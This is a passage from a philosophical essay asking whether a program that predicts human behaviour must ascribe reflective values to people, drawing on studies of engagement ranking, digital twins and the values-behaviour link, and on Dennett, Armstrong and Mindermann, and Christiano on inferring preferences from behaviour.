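According to code Twitter published that spring, its system estimated how likely a user was to do various things with a post, then added up these probabilities with different weights. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Predicted complaints and requests to see fewer such posts counted heavily against the post. The company therefore took some account of disapproval, but someone who writes a furious reply may never click "show less often".

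The audit is good evidence that a system built around predicting engagement can fail to give people what they say they want, but weaker evidence that such a system doesn't learn what they want. Milli and colleagues examined which posts the system showed, not what its internal variables represented. Some variable might have tracked which users were tired of political arguments, perhaps because it helped predict their replies, even if the ranking still showed those users just as many arguments. A preference about posts that someone reports in a survey may also be a passing mood, so comparing what people do with what they say is not quite the same as comparing their impulses with their reflective values.

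### Simulated individuals

Other researchers try to predict many different answers from the same person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on social issues. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would.

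On questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. The real people matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of about 0.85. Simulations based only on demographic details scored 0.71, so the interviews improved the predictions quite a lot.

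The interviews were less useful for predicting choices in economic games, where participants decided how to divide money or whether to trust somebody with it. Simulations based on interviews did not clearly predict these choices better than simulations based on demographics. There were only a few games, and people's choices in them can be erratic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a program that can predict what people say about trust can also predict whom they trust with money.

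The interview may well have helped because people talked about what mattered to them, but it may also have helped because they mentioned their jobs, churches, illnesses and past votes. Park and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the parts about values, so nobody can tell from their results how much those parts contributed.

A larger test of "digital twins", as researchers call such simulations, gave less encouraging results. Olivier Toubia and colleagues had asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, economic preferences and thinking skills. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) used the answers to build a twin of each person, then ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins and compared them on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's response and their twin's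 was only about 0.2. By the conversion used earlier, if a twin was above average on some measure, there was about a 56% chance that the person was too.

With the detailed information, the twins predicted how people differed from one another better than they did with demographic details alone, but they weren't much better at predicting a particular person's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, so a twin was often closer to an average person than to the person it was modelled on. The test shows that 500 past answers don't guarantee good predictions in new studies. But because the researchers combined many kinds of information, as with the interviews, we can't tell whether reflective values would have been more useful than another 50 questions about shopping.

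### Horizon, stakes and new situations

Values seem to become more useful as an event gets further away, at least for predicting what people intend. In *When values matter*, Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues found that people's values predicted their plans for the distant future better than their plans for the near future. In one of their experiments, practical considerations did more to predict plans for the near future. Somebody who values friendship may readily agree to help a friend move house next summer, but if the move is tomorrow, she will think about her back and whether she can borrow a van.

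On its own, this result could favour either side. A predictor should consider someone's values when predicting what she will say in January about her plans for July. To predict whether she turns up, it also needs to include the practical considerations that will have become relevant by then. Eyal and colleagues' experiments concern intentions, and Webb and Sheeran's review gives good reason not to treat intentions as acts.

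*How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about long forecasts. The study followed between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults, depending on the analysis, and compared their values with their behaviour one and two years later. A value was more strongly connected with later behaviour among people who considered it highly important. This was also true of donations to charity, which were connected with the values of tradition and universalism. So some information about values remains useful for at least two years. But the connection could last because people keep the same habits. If the donors had set up a monthly payment before the study began, their bank records might predict next year's donations better than what they said about universalism.

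There is much less evidence about stakes. The stakes are low when people give up 20 cents in a game or report a vote. High stakes might make values more important, since people think harder about whether to have a child than about what to have for lunch, or less important, since a person who would refuse a bribe of £50 may accept £50,000. None of these studies varied the stakes enough to show which effect is larger.

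Ouellette and Wood's results suggest that in unfamiliar situations, a predictor should rely less on past behaviour and more on intentions. Their review compared habits with intentions and didn't measure whether values also become more useful, as they might if people use them to decide what to do when they have no habit to follow. The digital twins did poorly on new studies, but we can't tell whether they lacked information about values or used the information they had badly.

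A proper test of line 4 would give one predictor a person's past behaviour, personality traits and stable desires, and give another the same information plus what she endorses on reflection. Both would then predict what she does over several years, including after a change such as a new job or a divorce. None of these studies did this, though the Italian voting study came closest by comparing values with the Big Five. *Personality traits and personal values* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that correlations between the two were generally not large, which supports treating them as different things. But personality traits are only one rival to values as a predictor. A voter who supports the centre-right because she believes in its policies could give the same answers about security, and vote the same way, as one who feels uneasy about change and wishes he didn't.

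## When the same behaviour fits different desires

Suppose a program correctly predicts everything a woman will do for the rest of her life, including what she will say about herself. According to line 5, the program will have ascribed stable desires and reflective values to her. But a second program might make the same predictions using a different account of what she values, and a third might make them without any account of what she values.

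### Ella's two interpreters

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett brings back Brown and Jones, the men who bet on dots, and has them interpret a woman called Ella. Each ascribes beliefs and desires to her, such as a wish to talk about football on Mondays, and uses them to bet on what she will do next. Their accounts agree in outline but differ in some details. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

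If she does, Brown may seem to have understood her better, but Dennett doesn't think this follows. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the years each man is right in some of their disagreements, and there may be no pattern in who is right that would help either of them predict better. Dennett accepts that evidence can refute an interpretation, for instance if its defender has to claim that someone thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil. But he holds that if both accounts are compact and reliable in the long run, there need be no deeper fact that decides which one describes what Ella really believes and wants.

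Suppose both men answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do. They agree on 900 and get 860 of those right, and each is right on 50 of the other 100, so both are right 91% of the time. If Brown gives each of his answers a probability of 91%, he needs about 436 bits to record what Ella did. Clare listens to both men and gives an answer a probability of about 96% when they agree and 50% when they don't. She needs only about 336 bits. Clare predicts Ella better than either man because she doesn't choose between their accounts. She still ascribes desires to Ella, but only as possibilities, much as Baker and colleagues' model treated the goals of their dots.

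Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, Dennett had seemed less worried about rival interpretations. He thought radically different but equally good ones mattered in theory but were "practically negligible" for human beings. A simple thermostat is easy to reinterpret. We can say it believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations fit. For a person, Dennett thinks only one is left in practice. He borrows the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison to coded messages, which are less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer they are.

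The two texts can be reconciled up to a point. The earlier one is about radically different interpretations, whereas Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella thinks and wants. But they disagree about whether she will kill herself, which is an important difference. *True Believers* also makes an exception for people who contradict or deceive themselves. Dennett says there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want. That exception could cover many people when the question is what they value, since many of us say we care about things we do little about.

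McCarthy's comparison also depends on the code having a short key. If a code replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but with thirty or so letters of English, usually only one key produces a message that makes sense. If the key is random and as long as the message, any message of that length could be the right one, and more text doesn't help. With people, the key corresponds to the rule that leads from what someone wants to what she does. Dennett keeps this rule short by assuming perfect rationality and making exceptions where he has to.

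### Planners that can explain anything

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer about a person's desires if the rule that turns them into behaviour might be anything. They represent her desires as a reward function $R$ and the rule as a planner $p$. They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if $p(R)=\pi$.

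Their first theorem says that

$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward function } R,\ \text{there is a planner } p \text{ such that } p(R)=\pi.$$

Let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy $\pi$. Since $p$ produces $\pi$ under every reward function, behaviour alone doesn't rule out any of them.

The obvious reply is to use Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair, since a planner with someone's whole life written into it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. They then describe three pairs that are absurd but nearly as simple as any:

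- **She wants nothing.** Every outcome has a reward of 0, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- **She wants to do exactly what she does.** In each situation, the act she would actually perform has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. The planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- **She wants to avoid everything she does.** The act she would perform has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0. The planner picks the lowest.

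Anyone who has a program for $\pi$ can build these pairs with a few more instructions. And anyone who has a compatible pair, however sensible, can get $\pi$ from it by running the planner on the reward function. Therefore

$$K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(p,R)+c\quad\text{for every compatible pair }(p,R),$$

where $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the length of those few instructions. The same method turns any sensible pair into its opposite. If we reverse every reward and have the planner reverse them back, the person has exactly the opposite desires and behaves just as before.

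This assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short. It also leaves open that a simplicity prior could favour the sensible pair. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of a description, so if the sensible pair were the simplest, an absurd pair only ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They argue for this but present it as a conjecture.

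One of their arguments is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program for the policy must reproduce these effects too, so this doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than that program. Their better argument is that the sensible pair must also specify which effects are errors. The policy includes the fact that someone pays more for chocolate when it tastes better and when she has just seen a high number, but not that the second effect is a bias. People disagree about which effects are biases, both between cultures and within them, which suggests that the policy doesn't determine the answer.

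A predictor with limited resources also cares about how long a program takes to run. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time doesn't solve the problem. The pair in which she wants nothing, for example, takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

### A gambler who says he wants to quit

Suppose Martin bets on a horse every Saturday and tells his sister that he wants to quit. The table gives three accounts of him. The numbers are the rewards ascribed to his options in each account, and the last row describes the planner.

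| Option | He wants to bet and reasons well | He wants to quit but is weak-willed | He wants to lose and reasons backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back a horse he expects to win | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Back a horse he expects to lose | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| How he chooses | Takes the highest | Adds 4 to any bet because of his craving, then takes the highest | Takes the lowest |

On all three accounts, he backs a horse he expects to win, and all three can explain what he tells his sister. On the first, he is lying to keep the peace, and on the second, he means what he says. On the third, he wants to annoy her but picks the answer that will annoy her least.

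The accounts could still make different predictions about other situations. Suppose Martin's sister brings him a form that would bar him from every betting shop in the country. We might expect him to sign it if he wants to quit and feels no craving at breakfast, and to refuse if he simply wants to bet. But neither outcome would settle the question. If he signs, a defender of the first account can say that he stops thinking clearly when his sister pressures him. If he refuses, a defender of the second can say that he puts off anything unpleasant. Even if we knew what he would do in every situation, we could adjust each planner until all three accounts fit perfectly. The calculation about drinkers and the clinic avoided this problem only because it assumed that people who disown a craving are more likely to seek help, which is an assumption about their planners.

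Ella's case is different because Brown and Jones make different bets. More evidence might favour one of them, even if Dennett is right that it need not. The three accounts of Martin agree about every bet, conversation and form, so nothing he does could favour one over another. In a footnote, Dennett mentions a closer parallel, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Similarly, calling Martin weak-willed means counting his bets as errors.

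Predicting Martin still requires knowing a good deal about him. A predictor with limited resources might well have one variable for how strongly a nearby betting shop attracts him and another for his wish to stop. By the standard of representation, it would then ascribe both desires to him. Even the account on which he wants nothing could contain these variables, since the shortest program for his policy might use them under other names. But the predictor doesn't need a further label that marks the wish to stop as what he really values and the attraction as interfering with it. If ascribing reflective values requires that label, line 5 doesn't follow from the first four lines.

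### A perfect predictor that thinks everyone is rational

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance from the preference stance, which treats a person as having preferences but not necessarily as pursuing them rationally. The two can look the same in practice, because Dennett also allows for mistakes. But we take the intentional stance to predict what people will do, and the preference stance to find out what they want so that we can help them get it. Armstrong thinks an account can be good for prediction but bad for finding out what people want. He regards the claim that someone has certain preferences as an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

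Most of us don't notice that we are choosing one interpretation of a person's desires over others. Armstrong explains this by arguing that evolution gave us an "empathy machine", which we use both to work out what people want and to predict what they will do. We even apply it to the weather. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder, but it is far more complex than electromagnetism for anyone who doesn't already have a model of an angry man. Similarly, calling Martin weak-willed may seem like a simple explanation only because we have been tempted ourselves. For an AI without this machinery, it might be simpler to assume that everyone is rational.

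Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has the world's video feeds and all of social science, predicts people perfectly, and still concludes that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong", he writes. If a man left his wallet on a train and then spent the afternoon ringing the lost property office, such an AI might say that he wanted to do each of these things at the time.

The AI would make no wrong predictions. Whether it would be wrong about what the man wants depends on whether there is more to having a desire than behaving in a way that fits it. Dennett holds that a person's beliefs are whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to her, and he would presumably say the same of desires. If several interpretations are equally the most predictive, he has no obvious way to call the AI's mistaken. But he could still object that the AI lacks the special explanation his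 rules require for a desire to lose one's wallet.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by asking what an AI would need to help people. He describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks even this version is far from solved.

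More accurate predictions don't resolve this difficulty. A perfectly accurate model of a driver would predict every exit she misses. An AI that copied it would miss them too, and to do better it would have to know that missing them was a mistake. In driving, a simple model of mistakes may be good enough, because drivers usually want to get somewhere and more or less know how. Christiano doubts this would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing everything they do. If we asked instead what the brain is trying to achieve, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

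Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, but he thinks developers would still lack an account of what people want. If he is right, a program could satisfy the first two lines of the argument while line 5 remained false.

Ascribing the wrong desires to a person could harm anyone who relies on that ascription. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does on a person's behalf, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Regret is how far the outcome falls short of the best one available. A program that only predicts her behaviour doesn't run this risk.

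### Looking inside the head

Different internal processes may lead two people to do the same thing, so one reply is that we should study the brain as well as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, and if all the hidden cards are equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 990. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

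Alice might call Bob's bet in a poker game because she wants the money, or because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a lot of it. In the first case, she calls because she works out from the cards that she will probably win. In the second, she calls because she concludes from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose. The two desires assign exactly opposite rewards to the outcome of this hand. If we could read the procedure Alice is following, we could tell which desire she has by whether it uses the cards or Bob's confidence.

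This is a good reply to the claim that nothing could ever separate two accounts that fit the same behaviour, but it only works if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A program may have a variable named "chance of winning", but neurons aren't labelled, so we would need something like Wentworth's embedding to find Alice's desires among them.

Knowing the whole procedure may not be enough either. In an earlier post, Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. We know everything about how it works, but there are several possibilities for what it wants. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, like forced brain surgery. It might have wanted to press the second all along, and the switch lets it do so. Or the switch might change what it wants. One commenter replied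 that for a living thing, we could ask whether flipping the switch harms its chances of surviving and reproducing. That might tell us whether the switch damages it, but only if we assume that undamaged creatures want what is good for them.

People are much more complicated than this machine, which might help. Suppose researchers found that one process in Martin's brain compares the likely results of betting and staying at home, and that the sight of a betting shop regularly interrupts it. Most people would take that as evidence that he is weak-willed. It would count against the account on which he reasons backwards, since no process in his brain would be searching for ways to lose. But we would still be assuming that the process which compares results reflects what Martin wants better than the one that interrupts it. Frankfurt's and Watson's disagreement about which desires are a person's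 own would arise again about parts of his brain.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we should give up. These judgements can't come from the policy alone, so people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as reasoning well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

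Dennett's procedure includes normative assumptions, as the word "ought" in his rules suggests. His list of basic desires limits the reward function, and his starting point of perfect rationality limits the planner. Together they exclude a Martin who wants to lose and reasons backwards. They don't clearly settle which of the other two accounts is right, because entertainment and keeping one's money are both normal things to want.

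A simple calculation shows how much depends on the planner. Suppose Martin now bets on only 80% of Saturdays. A common assumption in this kind of research is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If $D$ is how much more he wants to bet than to stay at home, then

$$\frac{P(\text{bet})}{P(\text{home})}=e^{\beta(D+k)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably he chooses what appeals to him most at the time. I added $k$, the extra pull of a nearby betting shop, which doesn't count as part of what he wants. Since 80% divided by 20% is 4, $D$ must equal $(\ln 4)/\beta-k$.

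| What we assume about the planner | How much more he wants to bet than to stay at home |
|---|---|
| Fairly reliable, no craving ($\beta=1$, $k=0$) | 1.39 |
| More reliable, no craving ($\beta=2$, $k=0$) | 0.69 |
| Fairly reliable, strong craving ($\beta=1$, $k=3$) | −1.61 |
| Tends to choose what he wants less ($\beta=-1$, $k=0$) | −1.39 |

The first two rows differ only in scale, which is usually harmless, but the third reverses what Martin wants. Someone who left out the craving would predict perfectly what he does on Saturdays but be wrong about whether he would rather bet.

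We could learn more if he moved to a town with no betting shops. If the craving disappears and nothing else changes, the account in the third row predicts that he will bet on only about 17% of Saturdays, whereas the one in the first row still predicts 80%. This difference depends on assuming that his basic desires stay the same when he moves. Otherwise, somebody could say that he has stopped wanting to bet. A predictor has a good reason to assume this stability, because one lasting set of desires is shorter to describe than a new set for every town. A plausible account may therefore help a predictor that has seen only part of someone's life to predict the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't need this help, since it already knows the whole policy.

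More recent work examines how much we can infer once we have chosen a planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how to infer a reward function from behaviour under three standard planners, including a perfect one and a noisily rational one. For each planner, they work out mathematically which reward functions would produce the same behaviour, and how far a person can depart from the planner before the inference goes wrong. Some ambiguity generally remains even when the planner is correct. They cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues showing that observing someone in several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

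They also think that no realistic model of how people turn desires into actions will be completely correct, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the planner cause small errors in the inferred desires. In an experimental study they cite, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a wrong planner can lead to large errors, but that these shrink as the planner improves. This is more encouraging than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since it suggests that an approximate account of human weaknesses could be useful. But we would still need a reason other than its fit with behaviour to think the account was approximately right.

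Skalse and Abate say that when the goal is to imitate people, it isn't fundamentally important whether the inferred preferences match anyone's real intentions, as long as they help with the imitation. The same should be true of prediction. A program might ascribe to Martin a desire that nobody who knew him would recognise, and keep that ascription because it predicted his behaviour well.

### Predicting what people say about their values

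Besides betting, Martin says he wants to quit, feels ashamed on Sundays, and gets angry if his sister calls him a liar. A program that predicts everything he does has to predict all this too, which might seem impossible without information about what he values.

Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that a policy includes everything a person says. All three accounts of Martin predict the same words but differ over whether those words are true. A predictor could know that Martin will call his bets a mistake without agreeing that they are one.

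This answer is less convincing for reflective values than for desires in general. If a person's values are, as Watson thought, the principles she would defend if she were calm and not deceiving herself, a program that can predict what Martin would say in any situation already has most of the information it needs to identify his values. It could predict what he would say when he is calm, rested and has no one to impress. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested describing possible reward functions to a person and seeing which she approves of.

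Somebody still has to decide which answers count. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. They also describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Martin might reject gambling after a talk with his sister and defend it after a talk with a friend who enjoys it. The program can predict both conversations, but those predictions don't determine which one reveals his values. Requiring that a person be "calm and not deceiving herself" narrows the choice, but deciding whether she is deceiving herself requires a view about what she really thinks.

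The program also has to predict how other people will treat Martin. If his sister believes he wants to quit and can't, she may offer to look after his bank card. If she decides he has been lying, she may stop lending him money. Which conclusion she reaches depends on her own normative assumptions, such as how much weakness she expects in somebody who sincerely wants to stop. To predict her, the program has to work out what she will think Martin values, even if it doesn't ascribe any values to him itself.
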